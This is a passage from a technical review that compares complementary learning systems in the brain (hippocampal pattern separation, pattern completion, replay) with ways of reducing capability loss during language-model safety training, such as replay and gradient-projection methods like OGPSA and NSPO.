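A language model resembles the neocortex as the theory describes it, in that its representations overlap and it has learned through many small updates on mixed material. If the comparison holds, the first remedy to try for the alignment tax is replay with a low learning rate, as the developers of InstructGPT did in part. Making the model's own representations orthogonal would add a feature of the hippocampus to a system that works more like the neocortex. That could still be useful, but the theory describes no precedent for it in the brain.

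### Artificial systems built on the theory

Jun, Marupudi and colleagues (2025) modeled both systems in *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems*. The slow system was a network that compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits. The fast system was a memory that stored the compressed codes of about 5% of the images. The model learned the ten digits two at a time. From the second pair on, the fast system turned random noise into codes resembling those it had stored, and the slow system trained on images reconstructed from these codes along with images of the new digits.

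A separate classifier tested whether the model still produced recognisable digits of the right kind. Accuracy was 89.71% with replay and 67.75% without it. The same slow network reached 95.55% when it was trained on all ten digits together, so replay recovered about four-fifths of the loss. Roughly one replayed image for each new one worked best, and much less or much more replay gave poorer results.

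Codes for images of the same digit were further apart in the fast memory than in the slow network, as the theory predicts. The slow network kept its overlapping codes, grouped by digit, and still avoided most of the forgetting. But the experiment did not compare the fast memory with one whose codes overlapped, so it shows that replay helps but not whether separation does. The slow network was also better at completing a partly hidden image, whereas the 1995 theory of McClelland and colleagues assigns that task mainly to the hippocampus.

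Another option is to leave the slow system unchanged. In *Episodic looking*, Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026) froze an image classifier and trained a small, sparse network, without replay, to adjust the signals passing through the classifier's middle layers. The combined system forgot less than the classifier did when trained directly, but was slightly less accurate overall than existing continual-learning methods. Rawlinson and Kowadlo suspect that the frozen representations held the system back, and plan to add replay to the slow network. The equivalent for a language model would be to leave its weights unchanged and put new learning in a separate module, which protects old abilities but limits how deeply the new learning can affect the model.

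### The biological case for replay

If memories move gradually from the hippocampus to the neocortex, damage to the hippocampus should destroy recent memories and spare older ones. Kim and Fanselow tested this in 1992. They put rats in an unfamiliar box, gave them 15 pairings of a tone with a shock, and damaged the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. When the rats were returned to the box, those operated on after one day showed hardly any fear. Rats showed more fear the longer the operation had been delayed.

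Zola-Morgan and Squire found a weaker version of the effect in monkeys that had learned which of two objects hid food. For pairs learned about a week before surgery, monkeys with hippocampal damage chose correctly a little over 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for healthy monkeys. For pairs learned 11 weeks before surgery, both groups scored about 70%. It is hard to explain why the damaged monkeys did better on the older pairs unless the memories had changed in the meantime.

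Recordings from sleeping rats show that something like replay takes place. Wilson and McNaughton recorded from 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once while rats explored. Neurons that fired together during exploration tended to do so again when the rats later rested or slept elsewhere, but had not done so in the sleep before exploration. In 1995 McClelland and colleagues considered this strong evidence of replay in the hippocampus, but acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that replay recreates activity in the neocortex.

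A more awkward gap in the theory is where the old material comes from. Learning about the penguin did not damage the network's earlier knowledge because the network kept seeing robins and oaks. A hippocampus that replays this week's events can supply new examples like the penguin, but the old ones must have another source. McClelland and colleagues suggest ordinary life, reminiscing, and perhaps activity in the neocortex itself during dreaming sleep. Their simulations simply assume that exposure to the old material continues at a steady rate. Developers who adopt replay also have to work out where the old examples will come from and whether they cover everything worth keeping.

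A study of timing in rats described by French supports the value of interleaving. Rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They were no faster to relearn the 40-second delay than they had been to learn the 8-second one, which suggests that the original learning was lost. Rats that first learned both delays together could later switch between them rapidly. French interprets the first group's loss as possible catastrophic forgetting in an animal. Rats have a hippocampus, so if he is right, having two memory systems does not protect every kind of learning.

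### Faster learning and more selective replay

The 1995 theory implied that the neocortex always learns slowly. In 2007 Tse and colleagues reported an exception. Rats spent weeks learning where in an arena to find food of several flavours. They then learned the places of two new flavours in a single trial, and damage to the hippocampus two days later did not erase these new memories.

McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, revised the theory to account for this. He returned to the living-things network and found that it could learn a new animal quickly and with little interference if the animal fitted what the network already knew. Learning about the penguin, which did not fit, was still slow and disrupted existing knowledge. In the revised theory, how fast the neocortex can safely learn depends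 on how well the new information fits what it already knows.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland included this in a broader update of the theory in 2016. They added that the hippocampus can combine several stored episodes to draw a new inference. It can also replay important or surprising events more often than they occurred, so the neocortex does not have to learn from events in proportion to how often they happen. Kumaran, then at DeepMind, told R&D World that the theory had inspired part of the company's game-playing networks, which store recent stretches of play and train on them in mixed order. The stored memories are plain records of the game, so their benefit comes from interleaving, not from pattern separation.

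McClelland, McNaughton and Lampinen asked in 2020 how much old material the neocortex needs to replay when it learns something new. They used networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and split each new item into a part that lies along dimensions the network already uses and a part that needs a new dimension. The network could learn the familiar part quickly without interleaving. The new part needed gradual interleaved learning, but if the item resembled only one branch of the network's knowledge, replaying items from that branch was enough. For example, learning about a new bird requires replaying other birds but not trees.

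The linear unit supports the same approach, since a request orthogonal to x_B needs no replay. In safety training, this would mean replaying mainly the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones, plus whatever else the updates turn out to disturb. The second group is harder to identify because it can include tasks with no obvious connection to refusals, such as competition mathematics.

### Challenges to the theory

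The evidence that old memories survive hippocampal damage is less consistent than the theory predicts. Nadel and Moscovitch argued in 1997 that some patients lose the detail of personal experiences going back decades, and that such memories may always depend on the hippocampus. This is a serious problem for the claim that memories of whole episodes move to the neocortex, but it matters less for general facts and skills, which are closer to what a language model might lose.

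Other work casts doubt on the division between a fast hippocampus and a slow neocortex. Kitamura and colleagues (2017) reported that when mice learned to fear a place, the prefrontal cells that would later support the memory were already selected on the first day and matured over the following weeks. Schapiro and colleagues (2017) argued that one pathway within the hippocampus uses overlapping codes and learns regularities quickly. Both fit a theory with two kinds of learning, but not one that confines each kind to its own part of the brain.

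Too much replay can also harm generalisation. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* (2023), Weinan Sun and colleagues modelled a world in which some experiences are unpredictable. When the model neocortex kept training until it reproduced every stored memory, it learned the noise along with the pattern and became worse at predicting new experiences. They propose that the brain transfers a memory to the neocortex only to the extent that this helps it generalise.

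*Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines* (Flesch et al., 2018) bears most directly on the choice between replay and separation. Volunteers sorted pictures of trees by one of two unrelated rules. Those who practised one rule at a time in long blocks did better on a later mixed test than those who practised both rules interleaved. Ordinary neural networks did worse after blocked practice because they forgot the first rule. The volunteers' mistakes suggested that blocked practice had helped them keep the two rules separate. Networks also forgot less under blocked practice if they had first learned how the pictures varied, without any rules. The training was far too brief to show much about how the neocortex changes over months, but the results suggest that people can sometimes avoid interference by representing two tasks separately, without interleaving them.

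## How the hippocampus separates similar memories

In the usual account, the hippocampus gives similar experiences dissimilar codes through a circuit involving three regions. The entorhinal cortex collects signals from the rest of the neocortex and sends them to the dentate gyrus, which has a very large number of cells that rarely fire. A few strong connections then carry the result to area CA3, which stores the memory.

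The idea goes back to David Marr, who proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus recodes its input through a layer of cells that each respond to a small combination of active fibres. Modern readers identify this layer with the dentate gyrus, according to *Memory, modelling and Marr*, a commentary on his paper. In 1994 two groups built models with realistic numbers of cells. Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls worked out which connections could force a new pattern into CA3. O'Reilly and McClelland, in *Hippocampal conjunctive encoding, storage, and recall*, estimated how well the circuit could separate patterns and how much this would impair recall.

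### From the entorhinal cortex to CA3

A rat has about a million granule cells, the main cells of the dentate gyrus, and about 300,000 pyramidal cells in CA3, according to Rolls (2013) in *The mechanisms for pattern completion and pattern separation in the hippocampus*. *Memory Disorders Related to Hippocampal Function*, a review, puts the number of fibres coming in from the entorhinal cortex at about 110,000 on each side of the brain. These figures suggest that the signals spread onto several times as many granule cells as there are incoming fibres, though Rolls doubts that granule cells outnumber entorhinal cells.

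Only 1 to 2% of granule cells are active at once, because inhibitory neurons silence all but the most strongly driven. Learning then strengthens the active inputs to the cells that fired, so each cell becomes tuned to a particular combination of inputs. For example, grid cells in a rat's entorhinal cortex each fire at many regularly spaced points as the animal moves, but a combination of grid cells can pick out a single place. In a simulation of this stage by Rolls and colleagues, granule cells came to respond to small, distinct places only if the model included both sparse firing and learning.

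The granule cells' outgoing fibres, called mossy fibres, make only about 46 connections onto each CA3 cell, which also receives about 3,600 direct connections from the entorhinal cortex and 12,000 from other CA3 cells. But the mossy fibre connections are large and close to the cell body, so a few active ones can make the cell fire.

### How much overlap the circuit removes

A simplified version of the circuit shows how combining inputs and firing sparsely reduce overlap. Suppose each experience activates a quarter of the entorhinal cells. Each granule cell receives input from three randomly chosen entorhinal cells and fires only when all three are active. Then (1/4)³, or about 1.6%, of granule cells fire, which is within the range the review gives.

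Suppose that half of the entorhinal cells active in one experience are also active in another. A granule cell that fired the first time will fire again only if all three of its inputs are among the shared cells, which has a probability of (1/2)³, or 1/8. When two patterns have equal numbers of active cells, their cosine equals the fraction of active cells they share, so the cosine falls from 0.5 to 0.125. O'Reilly and colleagues likewise explain separation by the fact that a combination of features recurs much less often than any one of them.

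This strict requirement keeps most granule cells from firing, so the layer has to be large to leave enough active cells to represent the details of the experience. About 1,700 cells would fire in a layer of 110,000, compared with about 15,600 in a layer of a million.

The small number of mossy connections can reduce overlap further. With 46 mossy inputs and 1.6% of granule cells active, a CA3 cell has on average 0.7 active mossy inputs. If it needs three to fire, about 3.5% of CA3 cells will fire, and which ones do depends on chance differences in wiring. On the direct entorhinal route, by contrast, an average of 900 of a CA3 cell's 3,600 inputs would be active. Nearly every cell would receive within 6% of that number, so no small group would stand out. O'Reilly and McClelland concluded that separation depends on how much the mossy signal varies between cells, not on its raw strength, and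 suggested that this is why mossy inputs are few and strong.

| Shared cells in the entorhinal cortex | Shared cells in the dentate gyrus | Shared cells in CA3 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 70% |
| 80% | 51% | 29% |
| 50% | 13% | 7% |
| 25% (unrelated experiences) | 1.6% | 3.5% |

The last row gives the overlap expected by chance, which is higher in CA3 because more of its cells fire. If the two requests in the Linux example went through both stages, their cosine would fall from 0.8 to about 0.29. The linear unit could then learn to refuse the harmful request and still comply with the harmless one, at about 0.6.

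Nearly identical experiences remain hard to separate. At 95% overlap, CA3 would still use most of the same cells for both. A more detailed simulation in *Selective inhibition in CA3* has a similar limit, with the dentate gyrus responding very differently to two inputs only when they differ by more than about 0.2 on the model's scale. Real granule cells have thousands of inputs, not three, so the percentages in the table illustrate the principle and do not predict actual electrode recordings.

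### Pattern completion

A stored memory is useful only if part of it can bring back the rest. Seeing a restaurant again may remind you who was at dinner there, what you ate and what you talked about. This is pattern completion, and the models assign it to the connections between CA3 cells. During an experience, each connection changes according to a simple rule:

change in weight = k × (activity of receiving cell) × (activity of sending cell)

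Here k is a constant. The rule links cells that were active together, so activating some of them later can reactivate the others.

*Memory, modelling and Marr* describes a test of this idea. Researchers bred mice that lacked NMDA receptors in CA3. Connections there can't strengthen without these receptors. The mice learned to use landmarks around a pool to find a platform hidden under the water. They had trouble finding it again only when the researchers removed most of the landmarks.

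Completion turns different inputs into the same pattern, so it can conflict with separation. Parking at work today is much like parking there yesterday, so the hippocampus could treat it as a new event to store or as an incomplete reminder of yesterday. If the hippocampus completes the old pattern while you are parking, it may fail to store a distinct memory of today.

O'Reilly and McClelland analysed this trade-off. Strengthening the active connections helps completion but reduces separation, because inputs that two experiences share then drive the cells that the first one used. Weakening the connections from inactive inputs reduces this side effect. They also suggested that the route through the dentate gyrus dominates when the animal stores something new, and the direct route from the entorhinal cortex when it recalls something old. Treves and Rolls accordingly predicted that an animal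 without working mossy fibres would struggle to form new memories but could still retrieve existing ones. Rolls cites a rodent experiment by Lassalle and colleagues that fits this prediction.

In the long run, however, completion depends on separation. Rolls gives an approximate formula for the number of patterns that CA3 can store and retrieve:

number of memories ≈ k × C / (a × ln(1/a))

C is the number of connections each cell receives from other CA3 cells, a is roughly the proportion of cells active in each pattern, and k is now a constant between 0.2 and 0.3. With 12,000 connections and 2% of cells active, the network can store about 36,000 memories. If a were 0.33, the value Rolls and colleagues measured in the macaque hippocampus, it could store fewer than 8,000. The formula assumes that the patterns are unrelated, and correlations between them lower the total. Storing too many memories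 can make much of the existing information impossible to retrieve.

### Recordings from animals

To show that a region separates patterns, an experiment must measure both how similar the region's inputs are and how similar its outputs are. Most experiments have measured only one of these directly.

Stefan Leutgeb and colleagues (2004) recorded from hippocampal cells in rats as the animals explored enclosures that differed to varying degrees. According to *Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampal CA3 and Dentate Gyrus* (Bakker, Kirwan and colleagues, 2008), even small changes activated a different set of cells in CA3, while many cells in the next area, CA1, fired in both enclosures.

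Jill Leutgeb and colleagues (2007) then recorded from the dentate gyrus as well, comparing rats' brain activity as they changed the shape of a familiar enclosure in small steps between a square and a circle. Small changes substantially altered the pattern of activity in the dentate gyrus and had less effect on CA3. When the surroundings differed more, new cells became active in CA3, but in the dentate gyrus mostly the same cells stayed active and changed how strongly they fired in each place. This reduces overlap, but the simple models describe a different mechanism, in which each experience has its own set of granule cells.

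The weaker response in CA3 could reflect pattern completion. *A Signature of Attractor Dynamics in the CA3 Region of the Hippocampus* simulated these recordings. The small change affected the dentate gyrus more than CA3 only when the model included connections between CA3 cells. In the model, these connections pulled CA3 activity back towards the pattern for the familiar enclosure.

Neunuebel and Knierim (2014) recorded from the dentate gyrus and CA3 at the same time while rats ran around a circular track with different surface textures, in a room with landmarks around the walls. After the rats had learned this arrangement, the researchers rotated the track and the landmarks in opposite directions. Activity in the dentate gyrus changed greatly, while activity in CA3 stayed much closer to its original pattern. CA3 had therefore restored some of the similarity that the dentate gyrus had removed,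 which is good evidence for pattern completion.

Despite these results, the hippocampus may store some similar experiences in overlapping codes. *An Information-Geometric Formulation of Pattern Separation and Evaluation of Existing Indices* notes that activity in the rodent dentate gyrus is less correlated than activity in either the entorhinal cortex or CA3. Since CA3 is the proposed memory store, stored memories may overlap more than the dentate codes do.

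It is also hard to tell which cells an electrode in the dentate gyrus is recording, and some earlier recordings may have included cells other than granule cells. *Pattern separation of spiketrains in hippocampal neurons* avoided this problem by using brain slices, where researchers can choose the cell and control its input. Individual granule cells turned similar sequences of input pulses into less similar sequences of output. This is direct evidence of separation in single cells, though not across the large populations that would encode a real event.

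### What happens when the dentate gyrus is impaired

McHugh and colleagues (2007) studied mice whose granule cells, in the dentate gyrus, lacked an essential part of the NMDA receptor. The mice learned normally to fear a box where they had received a shock, but were worse than other mice at distinguishing it from a similar, safe box. Their CA3 cells also changed their firing rates less when the mice moved from one setting to another. Because the study altered the dentate gyrus and measured the effects on both CA3 activity and behaviour, it provides stronger evidence than a recording alone.

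The firing rate of granule cells seems to matter too. *Calbindin regulates Kv4.1 trafficking and excitability in dentate granule cells* studied mutant mice whose granule cells fire more than normal. The researchers gave each mouse one shock a day for three days in a box with a metal grid floor. They then tested its fear there and in a similar box with a sloping floor, dimmer light and a smell of acetic acid. At first, mutant and normal mice both froze about as much in the second box as in the first. With more training, the normal mice learned to tell the boxes apart over several days, but the mutants had more difficulty. This fits the models, in which more active cells mean more overlap.

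The dentate gyrus is also one of the few places where the brains of adult rodents still make new neurons. Clelland and colleagues, whose work Rolls describes, reduced this production in mice and tested their memory in a maze with several arms. The mice had trouble choosing between arms that were close together, but not between arms that were far apart. Rolls suggests that new granule cells help by adding new random connections to CA3, though he is cautious about whether they have any function in adults.

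### Brain scans and memory tests in people

Bakker and colleagues looked for the same process in people. They scanned 18 volunteers who were judging whether pictured objects belonged indoors or outdoors. Some pictures were exact repeats of earlier ones, and others, called lures, showed slightly different versions of earlier objects. Nobody told the volunteers to look for repeats.

Many brain regions respond less to a picture the second time. If a region has a separate code for the lure, it should respond as strongly as it would to a new object. If it completes the old pattern, it should respond as weakly as it would to a repeat. Bakker and colleagues expressed the result as a score:

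bias = (response to first picture − response to lure) / (response to first picture − response to repeat)

A score of 0 means the region responded to the lure as if it were new, and a score of 1 means it responded as if the lure were a repeat. The score was 0.15 in the combined area of CA3 and the dentate gyrus, and ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 in the other regions, which included CA1 and the entorhinal cortex.

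*Reassessing pattern separation in the dentate gyrus* points out that the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the input, responded to lures much as it did to repeats. This suggests that the separation happened after signals left this region. But the evidence is indirect, because a scanner measures the combined activity of many neurons. The same neurons might have responded to both versions of an object and fired more when they detected a small change. Bakker and colleagues thought this less likely, largely because recordings from rodents show that the pattern of active cells changes. The human result therefore depends partly on assuming that people and rodents are alike. The scans also could not distinguish the dentate gyrus from CA3.

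*Successful retrieval of competing spatial environments in humans* (Kyle, Stokes and colleagues, 2015) compared patterns of activity within the hippocampus instead of its overall response. Volunteers explored four virtual environments, some with landmarks or layouts in common, and later recalled them in a scanner. Successful recall was associated with distinct patterns for the different environments. One environment was easily confused with the others and had no distinct pattern. When people tried to recall it, their hippocampal activity resembled the patterns for the other environments, and they made more mistakes.

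Telling similar things apart does not prove that neurons have separated them. *Pattern separation and pattern completion* describes the Mnemonic Similarity Task, which tests memory by showing people objects they have seen before, similar lures and unrelated new objects. Researchers often measure pattern separation by how well people reject the lures. But as Bakker and colleagues warn, someone can reject a lure by recalling the original picture in full and noticing the difference, which relies on pattern completion. People can also fail to reject lures because they paid too little attention or tend to answer "old" when unsure.

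Animal tests have the same weakness. *The Neurobiology of Fear Generalization* reports that mice without NMDA receptors in CA3 also showed fear in the wrong setting when tested soon after training. It attributes this to CA3's importance in quickly forming a representation of a place. The mice may have confused the two settings because they had learned too little about the original one, even if their dentate gyrus was working normally.

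### The dispute over human neurons

Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin, which also lets researchers record single neurons. Some neurons in and around the hippocampus respond to almost any picture of one particular familiar person or place. Quian Quiroga (2020) cited such recordings in *No Pattern Separation in the Human Hippocampus* to argue that human memory does not use the separated codes found in other animals. On this view, memories of meeting a friend at home and at a restaurant activate the same cells for the friend and different cells for the two places.

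Part of the argument against pattern separation was that a separate code for every combination of person and place would require too many neurons. Rolls (2021), in *On pattern separation in the primate, including human, hippocampus*, replied that the number of memories a network like CA3 can store depends on the connections per cell and the sparseness of firing, not on the number of possible combinations. He also objected that the human recordings had not compared the dentate gyrus with other regions, and that one task often took about six attempts to learn, whereas people remember an ordinary event after experiencing it once. In his model, CA3 cells represent "what" and "where" separately before learning links them. Recalling the person can then activate cells for the place, so finding cells that respond to several related things would not rule out separation.

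*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025), which Quian Quiroga co-authored, tested his view more directly. Nine patients learned short stories while the researchers recorded from 737 units (single neurons or small groups) in the hippocampus and amygdala. In most sessions, two stories featured one well-known person and two featured another, and each story had a different time, place and event. For example, the actor Jackie Chan might appear at the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas in one story and somewhere else in another.

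Only one of the 33 units that responded to a particular person or place responded differently to the two stories. A statistical decoder using the activity of all the units could identify the person or place 84% of the time, but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The patients learned the stories after a few attempts, so their brains must have represented the differences somewhere.

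Quian Quiroga (2025) argues in *Evidence of a completely different coding of memories in humans* that these results show people encode memories differently from rodents and monkeys. The results are strong evidence against the idea that most human hippocampal cells change their responses with context, but they are less informative about the dentate gyrus. The researchers could not tell which part of the hippocampus a cell belonged to, and they excluded neurons that fired less than once every ten seconds. That could have removed many granule cells, which fire rarely. The patients also heard each story at least ten times, so Rolls's objection about learning from a single event still applies.

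In a larger study, *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons from 16 patients and found a small number of the kind that Rey and colleagues had failed to find. In each trial, the patients saw a question, such as "Bigger?", which provided the context, and then two pictures to compare. 597 neurons responded to particular pictures and 200 to particular questions, with 73 in both groups. Only 50 neurons responded to specific combinations of picture and question, though chance would have produced about three.

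Bausch and colleagues conclude that pattern separation in this part of the human brain is limited. The two main groups of neurons could represent a picture in its context by firing together, and each group could keep responding to its own element, picture or context, when the other changed. This helps generalisation, because what someone learns about a picture in answering one question remains available for another. However, two memories of the same picture would overlap substantially, so the brain would need something other than dissimilar codes to keep them apart.

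Other recordings suggest that human neurons are less fixed than this. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) reported in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* that cells in the same part of the brain changed what they represented between a navigation task and a memory task. Switching between tasks is a much bigger change than switching between two stories, which may help explain the different results.

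*Cellular code for mnemonic pattern separation in the human hippocampus* (Kurilenko, Mosher and colleagues, September 2026) reported the first signs of pattern separation in single human neurons during a memory test. The study recorded 3,506 neurons from 97 patients as they judged whether they had seen each image before. Some new images looked so much like earlier ones that patients wrongly recognised them. One group of neurons responded differently to these images than to old images that patients recognised correctly. Patients gave the same answer in both cases, so the neurons were not simply signalling the choice, and hippocampal activity predicted whether the image was really old.

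This is the best evidence so far that human neurons preserve a distinction that the person fails to report. But the cells were spread across the brain, and their different responses to old and new images could reflect memory strength as well as the separation of the memory's code. Kurilenko and colleagues call the responses compatible with pattern separation. A conclusive test would measure the overlap in the entorhinal cortex and in identified granule cells while people learned similar events, which current electrodes cannot do.

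### Orthogonal codes in the cortex

The cortex can also separate information, though the best example concerns tasks rather than individual events. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) reused the tree-sorting task from the 2018 experiment. Volunteers decided whether to plant each tree. The right choice depended on how dense its branches were in one context and how dense its leaves were in the other, and a coloured frame showed which context applied. The volunteers worked out the rules from rewards and penalties, and their accuracy rose from 64% in the first test to 88% in a final test in a scanner.

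Flesch and colleagues measured how similar the brain's responses to different trees were, then compared the results with what several possible codes would produce. In one code, responses varied along one line with branch density in the first context and along a perpendicular line with leaf density in the second, and varied less with the irrelevant feature. This orthogonal code best fit the responses in three areas of the frontal and parietal cortex. The early visual cortex represented the trees in much the same way in both contexts.

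People with more orthogonal codes also kept the two rules apart better in their choices, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.38 across the three areas. Learning the rules better might have led to clearer codes, so the correlations do not show that the codes caused the better performance. Evidence from macaque neurons recorded in an earlier study was mixed. One monkey had orthogonal codes for two similar tasks, while activity in the other mainly followed a single feature.

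To see how such codes might develop, the researchers trained small neural networks on a simpler version of the task. Networks that began with large random weights learned up to ten times faster than those that began with small ones. They barely changed their internal representations, relying on a random expansion of the input somewhat like the one in the dentate gyrus. The networks with small initial weights developed orthogonal codes like those in the frontal and parietal cortex, and coped better with noisy input. In these networks, the signal for each context switched off many of the units that served the other task.

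The dentate gyrus and the frontal and parietal codes all reduce overlap, but the cortical code still allows generalisation. It separates the two rules while keeping trees with similar branches close together under the branch rule, so the volunteers could classify trees they had never seen. The cortical code also took extensive training to develop, and the networks learned it with the two tasks interleaved. Orthogonal task codes can therefore result from gradual, mixed learning, and they can also protect what a network already knows.

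## The view that safety updates should avoid the directions of general ability

Gradient projection restricts the weight update, whereas separated codes in the hippocampus or the cortex change how a network represents its inputs. The case for projection is that, to a first approximation, a small change to the weights alters the loss on any task by the dot product of that change and the task's gradient. A safety update that has a component along the gradient of the mathematics loss therefore makes the model worse at mathematics, while an update orthogonal to that gradient leaves the mathematics loss unchanged.

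The weights of a seven-billion-parameter model can change in seven billion independent directions, and any sample of the model's abilities depends on only a tiny fraction of them. There should nearly always be some direction that makes the model safer without affecting the sampled abilities. Ordinary safety training doesn't favor that direction, because it computes the gradient only from safety data.

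Supporters also argue that projection is more precise than a KL penalty or weight averaging, because it removes only the part of the update that would disturb the abilities the developers have sampled. They add that it needs far less general data than replay.

### From stored gradients to stored inputs

The method comes from research on networks that learn one task after another. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, had the network finish task A and then stored a gradient for each of 200 old examples. While the network learns task B, the algorithm subtracts from each new gradient g the parts that lie along the stored directions:

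g̃ = g − Σ (g · vᵢ) vᵢ

The vᵢ are orthogonal vectors of length 1 that span the stored gradients. A small step against g̃ still reduces the loss on task B, because the dot product of g and g̃ equals the squared length of g̃, which is positive unless the subtraction leaves nothing. In that case, learning stops.

The stored gradients describe how the network's outputs, rather than its loss, depend on its weights. When the network already answers an example well, the gradient of the loss is close to zero and carries little information about which weights the answer relies on, but the gradient of the output does not shrink toward zero in this way.

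Farajtabar and colleagues tested orthogonal gradient descent on five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. After learning all five in turn, an ordinary network classified 60.6% of the first version's digits correctly, compared with 79.5% for a network trained with orthogonal gradient descent. Another method, which stores old examples and uses their loss gradients, reached 85.5%, and a network trained on all five tasks together reached 93.2%.

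The stored gradients describe the network as it was at the end of task A, so they become less accurate as the weights move. This is why the method performed worse with large learning rates. In *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) proved that the method resists forgetting in an idealised setting where a network's gradients hardly change during training. They also stressed how much these changes matter in practice.

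Each stored gradient is as long as the list of weights, which makes the method expensive for large networks. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, found a much shorter record that does a similar job. For a layer that computes y = Wx, the gradient of the loss is

gradient = error × xᵀ

where xᵀ is the input written as a row. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of x, so training can change the layer's weights only along the inputs it receives. To protect the old answers, the algorithm needs to remember only which directions the old inputs occupied. It collects each layer's inputs on a sample of old examples and finds the few directions that account for most of their squared length, typically 95% to 99%. It then removes those directions from later updates.

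On ten scrambled-digit tasks, gradient projection memory averaged 93.9% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for orthogonal gradient descent, and used about 400 times less memory. Saha and colleagues also found that a higher threshold protects old tasks better but leaves less room for new ones. Five unrelated image datasets used up 78% of the available space, and once the space is full, the network can learn nothing more.

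Replay did better than projection when the network had to distinguish categories from different tasks without knowing which task an image came from. Saha and colleagues think some replay is unavoidable in that situation. A chat model is in a similar position because nobody tells it whether a request belongs with the harmful examples or the ordinary ones.

### OGPSA

Sun, Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to safety training as Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA). The method starts with a small reference set for each ability the developers want to keep. The main experiments used two sets of 200 examples each, one of general requests with helpful answers and one of factual questions with correct answers. Sets of 100 examples gave similar results.

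Every so many steps, the algorithm computes the average loss on each reference set and the gradient of that loss, g₁ and g₂. These usually overlap, so it converts them into orthogonal directions. It rescales g₁ to length 1 to get u₁, subtracts from g₂ the part that lies along u₁, and rescales what is left to get u₂. If almost nothing is left, it drops the second direction. At each training step, it then changes the safety gradient g to

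g̃ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂

and moves the weights by −η g̃, where η is the learning rate.

The conversion matters because subtracting the parts of g along g₁ and g₂ separately would remove their shared part twice. Suppose a model has three weights, with g₁ = (1, 0, 0), g₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and g = (2, 1, 2). Separate subtraction would leave (−1.2, −0.6, 2), which is not orthogonal to either g₁ or g₂. Subtracting the parts along the orthogonal directions u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1, 0) instead leaves (0, 0, 2). This vector has two-thirds of the original gradient's length, and a step along it changes neither reference loss to first order.

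The projected step is also the fastest way to reduce the safety loss under these restrictions. The vector g is the sum of a part inside the protected subspace and a part g̃ orthogonal to it. Any permitted direction v of length 1 is orthogonal to the first part, so the safety loss changes along v at the rate g̃ · v. This rate reaches its minimum, minus the length of g̃, only when v points opposite to g̃.

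OGPSA protects the average loss on each reference set, so an update could make the model worse at half of the factual questions and better at the other half without violating the restriction. But orthogonal gradient descent protects each stored example separately. OGPSA also computes its reference gradients from the loss. Farajtabar and colleagues avoided loss gradients because these carry little information about examples the network already handles well.

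The projection works in both directions. If a safety update would happen to improve the model's factual answers, OGPSA removes that benefit too. SAVeR² avoids this because it projects only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict. To derive that rule, Sun, Liu and colleagues compare a joint step with one that trains only reasoning, and show that the safety part costs reasoning about

−η × (safety gradient · reasoning gradient)

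per step, which is a loss only if the dot product is negative. The smallest correction that removes the conflict leaves the safety gradient exactly orthogonal to the reasoning gradient. At a cosine of −0.6, for example, the corrected gradient keeps 80% of its length.

### NSPO

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed the other line of work and stored inputs. Their method, NSPO, runs inside GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that SAVeR² also uses. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and a separate safety classifier scores them. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

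Before training begins, the researchers run the model on 1,000 reference examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. At each layer they collect the inputs for every token (a word or piece of a word) as the columns of a matrix K. If W is the layer's weight matrix and Δ is the total change that safety training makes to it, they want

ΔK = 0

because then (W + Δ)K = WK, and the layer responds to all the reference text exactly as before. The directions that satisfy this condition form the null space of K.

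K has one column per token, so it is too large to handle directly. KKᵀ is much smaller, with as many rows and columns as a layer input has entries, and it has the same null space. If KKᵀv = 0, then vᵀKKᵀv, which is the squared length of Kᵀv, is also zero. Kᵀv must therefore be zero, which means that no reference input has any component along v. *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) had already used the same construction for sequences of ordinary tasks.

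The algorithm finds the eigenvectors of KKᵀ, which are orthogonal directions. Each direction's eigenvalue is the sum, over all the reference tokens, of the squared component along that direction. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero in real data, so Niu and colleagues keep every direction whose eigenvalue is below 0.0005. NSPO then multiplies each gradient by ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the kept directions. This removes the gradient's components along all the other directions. Niu and colleagues compute the matrices once and do not update them.

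NSPO also drops the KL penalty that GRPO normally includes. Niu and colleagues argue that this penalty pulls the model back towards its less safe starting point and so works against the training. They prove that the projected step never opposes the safety objective, using the same kind of argument as Farajtabar and colleagues.

### What the guarantees cover

| Method | What the update leaves unchanged | Limits of the guarantee |
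|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal gradient descent | The outputs on each stored example | Small steps near the old weights |
| Gradient projection memory | Each layer's response to the main directions of old inputs | Steps of any size, apart from the directions it leaves out |
| OGPSA | The average loss on each reference set | Small steps, until the reference gradients go out of date |
| NSPO | Each layer's response to all the reference text | Steps of any size, apart from small eigenvalues |

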